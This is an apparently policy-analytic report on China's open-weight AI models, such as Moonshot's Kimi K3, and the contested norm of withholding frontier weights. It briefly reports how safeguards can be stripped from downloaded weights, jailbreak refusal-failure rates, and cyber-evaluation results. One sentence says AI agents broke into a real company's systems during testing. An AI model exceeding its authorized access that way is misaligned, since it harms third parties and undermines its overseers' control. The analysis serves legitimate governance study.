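# China's Open-Weight AI Models and the Dispute over Frontier Release Norms

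## Open weights, closed models and how release norms are disputed

The leading American AI laboratories mostly sell online access to their best models and keep the model files private, partly for commercial reasons and partly because they consider publication dangerous. Several Chinese companies publish the files of many of their models, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. Chinese officials defend this as fair to poorer countries. Two releases from 2026 show how far these practices have diverged.

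On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says this was mainly because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These partners use the model on computers run by Anthropic or one of three cloud companies, and only for cybersecurity.

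In mid-July Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, launched Kimi K3. The company conceded in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 still trailed the two strongest American models on the market. It also promised to release the full weights by 27 July, and did so. Anyone can now download K3, alter it and run it without telling Moonshot, while Anthropic's partners can do none of this with Mythos Preview.

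### Weights and forms of release

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, called weights. The program turns a text into numbers, combines these with the weights in layer after layer, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. Developers produce the weights through training, which takes a great deal of money and computing power. They start from more or less random values and adjust them over an enormous number of examples until the predictions are good. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes.

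Anyone who has a model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a small set of new examples, such as legal documents or text in a language the original developer neglected. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training, and it can change almost anything about how the model behaves.

A model's release can take several forms between fully secret and fully public. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Irene Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar scale, with a separate level for services that let customers fine-tune a model on the developer's machines. Five forms are enough to describe the dispute over Chinese models.

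| Form of release | Example from 2026 | What the developer can still do | What the user gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Mythos Preview inside Anthropic, from 24 February | Monitor, refuse, patch and withdraw at will | Outsiders gain nothing |
| Selected partners | Mythos Preview, from April | All of the above, and choose each user and purpose | Early use for approved work |
| Public service | Kimi K3 in its first days | Monitor, refuse requests or customers, patch, withdraw | Use for a fee, without special hardware; sometimes limited fine-tuning |
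| Downloadable weights | Kimi K3, from 27 July | Set licence terms and publish newer versions; no hold over existing copies | Privacy, freedom to alter the model, independence from the developer |
| Full open source | Uncommon; none of the models named here | The same as with downloadable weights | All of this, and the means to study and rebuild the model |

A developer's control over a model changes most when the weights become public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws its main boundary at that point, after which the developer can no longer update safety filters, revoke access, watch for patterns of abuse or shut the system down. This is because requests to a downloaded model run on someone else's machine, whereas requests to a hosted model pass through the developer's computers, where the developer can log them, block them or swap in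 a corrected model overnight.

A developer can ship filters along with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that a user who has the files can trivially disable the filters. Enough fine-tuning will also undo the refusals that the developer trained into the weights. On this account, anti-tampering techniques can at best make harmful fine-tuning onerous. Outputs are also harder to trace, because a service provider can watermark everything its model produces, but a user with a local copy can remove the watermark. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a single altered copy can then spread to many people who could not have altered it themselves.

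Anthropic's later models show how a developer can control a closed model after release. For the successors of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the company keeps customers' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Anthropic also sells the same underlying model more widely as Claude Fable, with safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations after the US government lifted export controls on it. Someone worried about misuse may see this as evidence that withdrawal works, while a customer may conclude that it can lose a hosted model for reasons unconnected with its own conduct.

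Moonshot offers K3 both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. When the hosted service drew more traffic than expected, the company suspended new consumer subscriptions, according to Global Times' *China's Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3*. It can restrict people who have downloaded the weights only through a licence. Under that licence, a company that sells access to models as a service, and whose group takes in more than 20 million US dollars within twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Licences restrain users who can be sued and want to stay on good terms with the developer, but probably few others. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, mention the allegation that Chinese military users worked with models from the American company Meta, although Meta's licence forbade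 it.

The gains for users are also limited. Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used for such models. Most firms and nearly all individuals cannot run a private copy on that scale and will rent K3 from a hosting company instead. Willison counted seven hosts on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, on the day of the release, most of them charging Moonshot's own prices. Renters get less privacy than owners because the host handles their requests, but they can change hosts if one raises its prices or closes. Renting may still only shift dependence to the host. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues point out in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that a country that uses an open model through a foreign firm's cloud still has reason to worry about relying on that firm.

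### Open-weight and open-source

K3 is not, strictly speaking, an open-source model, though people often call it one. The Open Source Initiative, which has long maintained the definition of open-source software, has also published a definition for AI. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, quotes the AI definition's four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it. Fully studying a model requires the training code and information about the training data, because without them nobody can find out what went into the weights or reproduce them.

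K3 falls short of being open source in two ways. Moonshot has not released the model's complete training data or every part of the training process, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, although The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that it did publish a technical report and some of the supporting software. The licence also requires large hosting companies to ask permission. A permissive licence alone would not be enough, since the *International AI Safety Report* classes DeepSeek's R1 as open-weight even though DeepSeek released it under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

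In English, Moonshot AI is careful to use "open-weight" in its model card, *Kimi K3*, and Willison credits the company with never describing the licence as open source. Chinese usage is looser. The ordinary word is 开源 (*kaiyuan*, literally "open source"), which the Chinese technology news outlet 36Kr applies to the publication of K3's weights in the headline of *Kimi K3正式开源，3万亿模型权重全球开放* (2026). This probably explains why Global Times, a state newspaper, reports in English that Moonshot described K3 as an "open-source model".

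Chinese official texts also use "open source" loosely. Meinhardt and colleagues trace state support for "open source" AI back to the national AI development plan of 2017 and find the term again in the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, which Beijing addressed to other governments. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the state news agency, calls K3 "open-weight" but describes the national policy it illustrates as a push for "open-source AI". It is therefore safer to read an official Chinese promise of open source as a promise of weights, unless the text mentions data and code. Weights are useful to someone who wants to run or adapt a model, but much less useful to a researcher or regulator who wants to know how it was made. Critics call such incomplete openness "open washing" when it is presented as open, and Foster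 reports that they use the term of leading AI firms generally, so the practice is not unique to China.

### The main developers

The discussion below focuses on four Chinese companies. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou startup that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, shook global stock markets with its R1 model in January 2025. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models, which in September 2025 became the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing them. Moonshot AI, whose investors include Alibaba and Tencent, makes Kimi. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models.

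Among American companies, OpenAI keeps its flagship models closed but has published the weights of a less capable model, gpt-oss-120b. Anthropic offers its Claude models only as a hosted service. Google does the same with its leading Gemini models but publishes the weights of smaller models under the name Gemma. Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models, and many Chinese laboratories built their first language models on Llama.

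Chinese and American developers do not divide neatly into open and closed camps. In July 2026 a group of companies sent Washington a letter, which OpenAI and Google also signed, asking it not to place sweeping restrictions on downloadable models. Amazon and Anthropic had not signed when Digital Trends reported on the letter. The big American closed developers all withhold the weights of their most capable models, but they do not share a general opposition to open weights.

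### Norms and ways of disputing them

It is not obvious that this shared practice amounts to a norm. Political scientists mostly follow Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, who in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) defined a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A habit becomes a norm when the members of a group expect it of each other and criticise those who depart from it. Finnemore and Sikkink also described a life cycle. First, committed advocates try to persuade others that a standard is right. If they win over a critical mass (for international norms, roughly a third of all states), others join in a cascade, largely because they want to be seen as respectable members of the group. Finally, people internalise the norm and stop arguing about it. The campaign against landmines reached critical mass in 1997, when about 60 states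 supported a ban, and by the end of that year more than 120 had signed the treaty.

The disputed norm is roughly that a developer should not publish the weights of a frontier model unless it has good grounds for thinking that publication is safe. On the evidence so far, this norm is in the first stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's theory, norm emergence. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that the industry had no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish weights, and that one company could freely release a kind of model that another considered too dangerous. Anthropic withheld the weights of Mythos Preview and also restricted the hosted service, but this was a judgement about a single case, and the company said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, did not require it. The theory should be applied with some caution because Finnemore and Sikkink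 had states in mind, and their tipping point of about a third of all states has no clear counterpart among a dozen or so laboratories.

Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguish two kinds of objection to a norm in *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020). An actor can dispute the norm's validity by arguing that nobody should be bound by it. Japan, for example, rejected the moratorium on commercial whaling as unjustified before leaving the International Whaling Commission in 2019. An actor can also accept a norm but dispute its application to a case, as US government lawyers did in 2002 when they argued that certain interrogation methods fell short of torture. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect that disputes over application can leave a norm intact or even strengthen it, because both sides keep affirming it, while lasting and widespread attacks on validity tend to weaken it. Governments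 that disagree about which AI models are dangerous can negotiate over tests and thresholds, but they have much less to negotiate about if one of them thinks that withholding models is wrong in principle.

Another possibility is localization, which Amitav Acharya described in *How Ideas Spread* (2004). Local actors take up a foreign norm and rework it to fit their own beliefs and interests. In his example, Southeast Asian governments in the 1990s adopted the European idea that rival states should build security together, but turned it into informal consultation without binding duties or the European attention to human rights.

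These distinctions provide a test for classifying Chinese releases. An actor contests the norm by giving reasons against it or against applying it to the case. Publishing weights without giving such reasons is only non-compliance, and only from the standpoint of those who hold the norm, since a developer that never accepted it may see nothing to comply with. An actor that adopts the norm but changes its terms is localizing it. The test is based on stated reasons and published conditions, so it does not determine motives. A company may object to withholding weights on principle and also make money from releasing them.

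Xinhua's article on the release of K3 accuses Western industry leaders of following a "closed" path that leaves a few companies and nations in control of both the benefits and the risks of AI. This is an argument against withholding models as such, so it contests the norm's validity, but it comes from China's state news agency and may not reflect Moonshot's own view. Moonshot's statement, as Global Times reports it, praises open weights for cheaper access, innovation and privacy, and adds that a broad, open ecosystem is the best environment for a technology as far-reaching as artificial general intelligence. The statement also contests the norm's validity, though only thinly, because the reported version does not address the danger of misuse. It treats the technology's power as a reason for openness, whereas Anthropic treated it as a reason for restraint.

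The licence and the wait before the weights appeared don't make K3 a case of localization. The licence protects Moonshot's income from large hosting companies, and Moonshot said it needed the wait to settle technical details with the firms that would run the model. K3 would have been a case of localization if Moonshot had held the weights back until the model passed a safety test of the company's own design.

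## The Western case for withholding frontier weights

Developers have withheld language models for safety reasons since GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, less than a thousandth as many as K3, and could write about a page of coherent text. OpenAI published only a much smaller version. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It knew that other groups could reproduce the model, but hoped that few would do so at first and that researchers would use the time to discuss what to publish.

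OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and shared the largest ones early with partners in AI and security research. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the stages were meant to allow time to study risks and benefits before each larger model came out. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some researchers had thought the delay a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. The outcome did not settle which group was right, since GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing.

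OpenAI withheld weights again in 2020, when it offered GPT-3 only through an online service. Its announcement cited commercial income as a reason, along with the ability to respond to misuse. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who had both worked on GPT-2, later co-founded Anthropic.

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess their models for severe risks and to publish thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Signatories agreed to protect "proprietary and unreleased" weights against theft, but each company could still decide which weights to release. Meta and the French laboratory Mistral, which both published weights, could therefore sign alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai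 also signed, under its former name.

The companies set the thresholds in their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework pairs dangerous capabilities with recommended levels of protection against weight theft. Anthropic tightened its protections against weight theft when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

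These frameworks do not generally ban open weights, but their safeguard requirements rule out releasing the weights of a dangerous model, because users could remove the safeguards from their copies. The frameworks also include commitments to protect weights from theft, since a thief could do the same. All these commitments are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own framework.

### Mythos and Astra

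Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. It had never before published a model card, the document that reports a model's test results, without also selling the model, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic has since extended Project Glasswing, its programme for selected partners, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Security teams and life scientists can now apply to Anthropic for the current version, Mythos 5.2.

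OpenAI planned from the start to sell GPT-6 Astra widely and to restrict only some of its functions. On 1 September 2026 it announced that Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for that level, either of which is enough:

- The model can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
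- The model can plan and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI first gave Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company said a programme for defenders, called Daybreak Blue, would follow.

Such arrangements require both companies to host the model. OpenAI uses automated classifiers to catch dangerous requests, applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky, and keeps staff on call around the clock to deal with new ways of tricking the model.

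### The argument in five premises

Statements by Anthropic and OpenAI supply the parts of the following argument for withholding the weights of a particular model:

1. The model could help someone cause severe harm.
2. People who have the weights can remove the safeguards.
3. The developer cannot reverse publication.
4. Publication would add materially to the harm that existing models and tools already make possible.
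5. Withholding the weights buys time, and defenders use it.

The argument applies to one model at one time, so it can be sound for Astra but not for a weaker model, or sound this year but not next year.

The evidence of severe harm is much stronger for cyberattacks than it was for GPT-2's fake news. OpenAI tested Astra on twenty serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During this test the model also found and exploited two flaws that were new to the maintainers. In other tests, led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI designed and ran these tests on a product it was about to sell, and a sceptic can cite GPT-2 as a case of a laboratory overrating the danger of its own model. But the flaws Astra found are in real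 software, and OpenAI says it is reporting the two new ones to the maintainers, who can check them. OpenAI's agents have also broken into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation.

The argument about biological harm rests more on reasoning. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei, now the company's chief executive, worried that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defenders would need years to respond. He treated this as a risk to test for before release, and gave no test results.

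Few people dispute that users can remove safeguards from downloaded weights. OpenAI's researchers did it to gpt-oss before its release in August 2025, and the model stayed about as capable. A more promising objection to withholding weights is that safeguards on hosted models also fail. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, the model did not refuse 8.5 per cent of requests. But the provider of a hosted model has other defences behind the refusals and can fix a weakness when someone finds it.

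Developers might instead leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that users have less to unlock. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes this filtering as fairly promising for whole fields of science, including the biology relevant to weapons, although one attempt with gpt-oss had little effect. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. It therefore offers the least help in cybersecurity, where the evidence of danger is currently strongest.

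Even advocates of open weights accept that publication is irreversible. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July open letter to Washington that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August, concedes that developers can't control weights after release. But for many users, permanence is an advantage. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers of closed models regularly retire them, after which scientists can't reproduce earlier results. A government can also use a developer's ability to withdraw a model for its own purposes, as with the export controls on Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to that model and to Fable 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance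 Framework* (2026).

Defenders of withholding can reply that permanence is a reason to publish later, after a period of hosted use. *Open Technical Problems* recommends research on this kind of staged release, because a developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans while it still has control. This reply works only if the developer eventually publishes the weights, because hosted use alone does not give users the independence some of them want.

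### The dispute over marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues made the most influential criticism of the argument. They asked how much risk open models add to what closed models, web search and other existing tools already allow, and proposed six steps for assessing it. An analyst should identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, show what open models add, consider how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties. They applied these steps to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. For instance, a study showing that an open model can give accurate information about a pathogen proves little about added risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

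Kapoor and colleagues found clear evidence that open models had worsened the problem of sexual images made without consent, because users could adapt the models to depict particular people. But they judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low in early 2024. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Project Glasswing tries to make the first assumption true by giving defenders the tools first. Publishing a model like Mythos Preview immediately would have given attackers the same tools on the same day. The 2024 critique therefore gives less support to publishing today's strongest models than its conclusion about cyber risk suggests.

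A gap in the evidence also does not mean that a release is safe. Kapoor and colleagues say that the incomplete studies may be right but do not demonstrate an increased risk. The disagreement is then largely over who should bear the burden of proof. Advocates of withholding assign it to the developer because a mistake would be permanent, whereas the open letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

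OpenAI applied a version of the marginal test before it published gpt-oss. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to the High level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. To find out, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and compared the results with other models.

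The altered model performed worse overall than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was also below the High level. In biology it was at most slightly ahead of the best open models. OpenAI's internal safety advisers accepted that even the altered model did not reach the High level, and the company published the weights. The comparison with open models probably overstated the added risk somewhat, because Wallace and colleagues had not given those models the same hostile training.

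All three open-weight models in that comparison were Chinese: DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. Once such models are public, an American release of similar strength adds little risk, so the Chinese releases made it easier for OpenAI to justify its own. Marginal risk has a weakness as a rule for release, because if every developer compares a new model only with the latest public one, each increase in risk can look small while the total keeps growing. A developer can avoid this by also setting an absolute limit, as OpenAI did with the High level.

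### Defenders, power and money

The last premise is that withholding delays attackers and that defenders make good use of the delay. Anthropic hoped its Glasswing partners would repair important software before attackers had comparable models. In OpenAI's broader scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, people prove their identity and get more powerful functions at higher levels of verification. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reports that in April 2026 OpenAI was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The premise depends on participants repairing flaws, but neither figure measures how many they have repaired. Rival releases may also shorten the delay.

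The signatories of the open letter object that defenders need models as capable as their attackers' and that many independent teams will find more flaws than a few chosen ones. The objection is serious for a small company or a foreign hospital that runs vulnerable software but isn't among those chosen. Wider verification schemes help such users, who must still apply to an American company and accept its decision. Amodei disputes that wide access generally helps defenders more than attackers, and considers it at least as likely to help attackers more. For example, a software maker can send out a repair within days, but no one can vaccinate a population that fast. Different release rules for different dangers would probably fit the evidence better than a single rule.

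Kapoor and colleagues argue that the developer of a closed model alone decides what counts as acceptable behaviour, and that open weights spread this power to decide among many people. The letter adds that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Kapoor and colleagues admit that open weights are only a partial remedy, because the supply of chips and computing power remains concentrated. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Such tests would take part of the decision away from companies, though not necessarily from the governments of the richest countries.

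The commercial objection is that firms call publication dangerous because it would ruin their business. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all depend on selling access to closed models. Amodei replies that he has never sought a ban on open models or aimed for protection from competition, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. What the companies have given up is some evidence of their sincerity. Anthropic declined to put its best model on general sale, and OpenAI says that tighter security has brought great cost and delays to its research.

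Safety, however, explains only part of the case for withholding weights. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* observes that the leading laboratories do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs. Many older models are no more capable than models anyone can already download, so the fourth premise fails for them. Even if the five-premise argument is sound for Mythos and Astra, it could still leave most closed models without a safety justification. The first companies to sign the open letter also had interests to protect. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of them sold a closed frontier model, and Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on.

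### Whose norm it is

Western laboratories have never shared a single rule on releasing weights. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, including a version with 405 billion parameters that it presented as a rival to the best closed models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote at the time that selling access to models was not Meta's business. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published as AI grew more powerful, and the company has since turned to closed flagship models. Mistral moved towards openness with its large models and published Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 under a licence that permits almost any use.

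The release of gpt-oss is better evidence for a norm than against one. OpenAI treated publication as something it had to justify, tested a worst case and published once the model had passed, which is close to what the norm requires. Signing the open letter did not commit OpenAI to anything different, since the letter does not demand that any company publish its strongest model. Meta, Mistral and eventually Amazon signed it too. Anthropic still has not, but even its position is conditional, since Amodei says testing should determine whether a given open model is too dangerous.

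Western governments have mostly declined to adopt the norm. In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open weights, partly so that American models would become standards abroad, but left developers to decide whether to release them.

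*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, August 2026) reported that the White House had exempted American open-weight models from its new voluntary review of frontier models. If so, the review omits the models that developers could not withdraw after release. Tom's Hardware reports that the administration was, however, considering a ban on Chinese models. Such a ban would restrict use of the weights in America but would not stop anyone from publishing them elsewhere.

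If the US government wanted to enforce the norm, it would face legal and practical obstacles. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, which the US constitution protects, and wants any licensing system to include safeguards for speech. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that export controls can work only at certain points in the supply chain, because developers lose control of the weights once they are public.

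The European Union regulates open models without forbidding them. Its AI Act exempts developers who publish weights under a free and open-source licence from some duties to document their models. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not they publish it. The Act is thus closer to the Seoul commitments than to a ban on publication.

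AI safety researchers have done much to develop the norm. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, weighs the risks of publication against its benefits and looks for other ways to obtain those benefits. But this community is also divided. *Open Technical Problems*, which has authors from the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Safety and one from Hugging Face, focuses on making open models safer.

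The norm is therefore Western mainly because its best-known adherents are American companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google apply it to their most capable models, and part of the safety community argues for it. Meta has moved towards it, Mistral largely has not, and neither the United States nor the European Union has made it law. A Chinese developer that publishes a frontier model's weights departs from the practice of a few competitors and can cite American government policy in its defence.

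## The Chinese government's case for open weights as fairness and capacity-building

Chinese officials defend open models by arguing that a few rich countries hold most of the benefits of AI, and that poorer countries need models they can run and adapt themselves. These arguments rarely appear in American policy documents. The Chinese case is spread across a national plan, two diplomatic initiatives and a presidential speech, and it changed a good deal between 2017 and 2026.

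### Open source in the official texts

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its national AI plan in July 2017. DigiChina's English translation, *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), lists "Open-Source and Open" as one of four basic principles. Under it, officials are to "advocate the concept of open-source sharing" so that companies, universities and research institutes innovate together, and to promote the exchange of technology between the armed forces and civilian industry. Fairness to other countries is not part of the principle. The plan aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The drafters also can't have meant today's kind of language model, because the research that led to it had only just come out.

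China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs introduced the fairness argument in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023, which also circulated as a United Nations document. The Initiative declared that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It called on the world to share AI knowledge and "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms". None of the later texts promises as much, and this passage makes no exception for dangerous systems. But the Initiative also asked developers to build AI that can be monitored and traced. Developers can do little monitoring or tracing once copies of their models run on other people's machines, and the ministry did not explain how to reconcile the two requests.

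The wording was more careful by July 2025. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) supports cross-border open-source communities because they lower the cost of innovation and make AI services more accessible. But it also proposes a compliance system for open source and safety guidelines for open-source communities, and it limits the promised free flow to "non-sensitive technology resources". The plan does not define "non-sensitive", so a government could use the word to hold back a dangerous model or merely to protect commercial and military secrets. A separate point on capacity-building lists joint laboratories, training programmes, shared datasets and help with infrastructure, but not open models.

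On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he had never attended before. The official English text is *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026). He mentioned open source once, in the first of four points, when he urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Three other passages bear on the dispute over weights:

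- In his second point, on security, Xi warned against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and said that no country should put its own security ahead of everyone else's. He named no country, but American controls on chips and models are the likely target.
- In his fourth point he promised help with capacity-building for the Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, to "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". He had begun the speech with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, so he was probably thinking of countries that benefited late from earlier technologies.
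- Near the end he said that governments must keep refining their measures to "forestall loss of control".

Xi's reference to losing control of AI in particular was the first that Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies knew of, she wrote in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, DigiChina's collection of short comments by specialists. She was unsure what he meant. Chinese officials also use "control" to mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

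On the day of the speech, the conference also issued a statement, which the Chinese news outlet Jiemian published in English as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). It describes open source as a vital pathway to inclusive AI, but with more qualifications than Xi gave. It says countries should encourage open-source ecosystems "in a responsible manner", respect the independent choices of companies and protect intellectual property. This wording allows a company to keep its best model closed. The statement also warns that frontier models could threaten banks, power grids, telecommunications and transport, and asks leading companies to develop them prudently and with guardrails.

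### Two readings of the speech

Some observers took Xi's sentence on open source as a firm commitment. Quartz (2026) reported that he had framed China as the leading advocate of open-source AI, and Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* states that he encouraged open source "without conditions". The text gives this reading some support, since Xi's sentence has no qualification and the Chair's Statement does. Moonshot also launched Kimi K3 on the opening day of the conference and published the weights ten days later, and no official stopped it.

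Graham Webster, who edits the DigiChina project at Stanford University, disagrees. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that Xi supported openness in the first of his four points and demanded security and control in the second, but did not say how to balance them. Webster compares this with a formula that Xi has used since 2014, in which development and security each depend on the other. Chinese regulation of generative AI likewise requires the state to give both equal emphasis. He also points out that "open source and openness" is an old phrase from the 2017 plan, so Xi was not announcing a new policy by using it. He thinks the government has embraced open models but has not decided what the limits should be.

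Both readings can explain K3's release. Webster thinks Beijing can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, so he infers that officials did not consider K3's risk unacceptable. Someone who believes Xi's support is unconditional would infer the same. The readings differ on what officials would do if they considered a future model dangerous. Webster expects them to intervene at some threshold, though perhaps later than foreign observers hope, whereas unconditional support would mean allowing the release.

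Webster's reading fits the documents better. The 2025 Action Plan and the Chair's Statement both attach conditions to openness, and it would be odd for Xi to have dropped them on the day the statement came out. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China takes a similar view in the DigiChina collection. She concludes that China is not ready to give up open source yet, but she expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. The limits that Chinese authorities began to place on releases later in 2026 also support Webster's reading.

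### Geneva and the new organisation in Shanghai

Ten days before the speech, Chinese officials had made the same argument at a panel they hosted at AI for Good, a United Nations summit in Geneva. Yu Xiaohui, the head of a government think tank, said there that open source was good for all countries and all people. Semafor's *China pitches the world on open-source AI* (2026) calls the contrast with expensive and restricted American models "implicit". Officials from Russia, Pakistan, Zambia and the Maldives also spoke, and they repeatedly raised the concern that a few rich nations might keep the benefits of AI for themselves.

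On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among them. Eight more governments, including Vietnam, Tanzania, Iran and Georgia, signed at the end of the month, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

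Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO's purposes include bridging the "AI divide", the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that don't. One of its functions is to encourage members to develop an open-source ecosystem together. Others are to help with capacity-building, coordinate technical standards and match members who need AI products with members who supply them. On Magliveras's account, the open-source clause does not oblige any member, including China, to have its companies publish weights.

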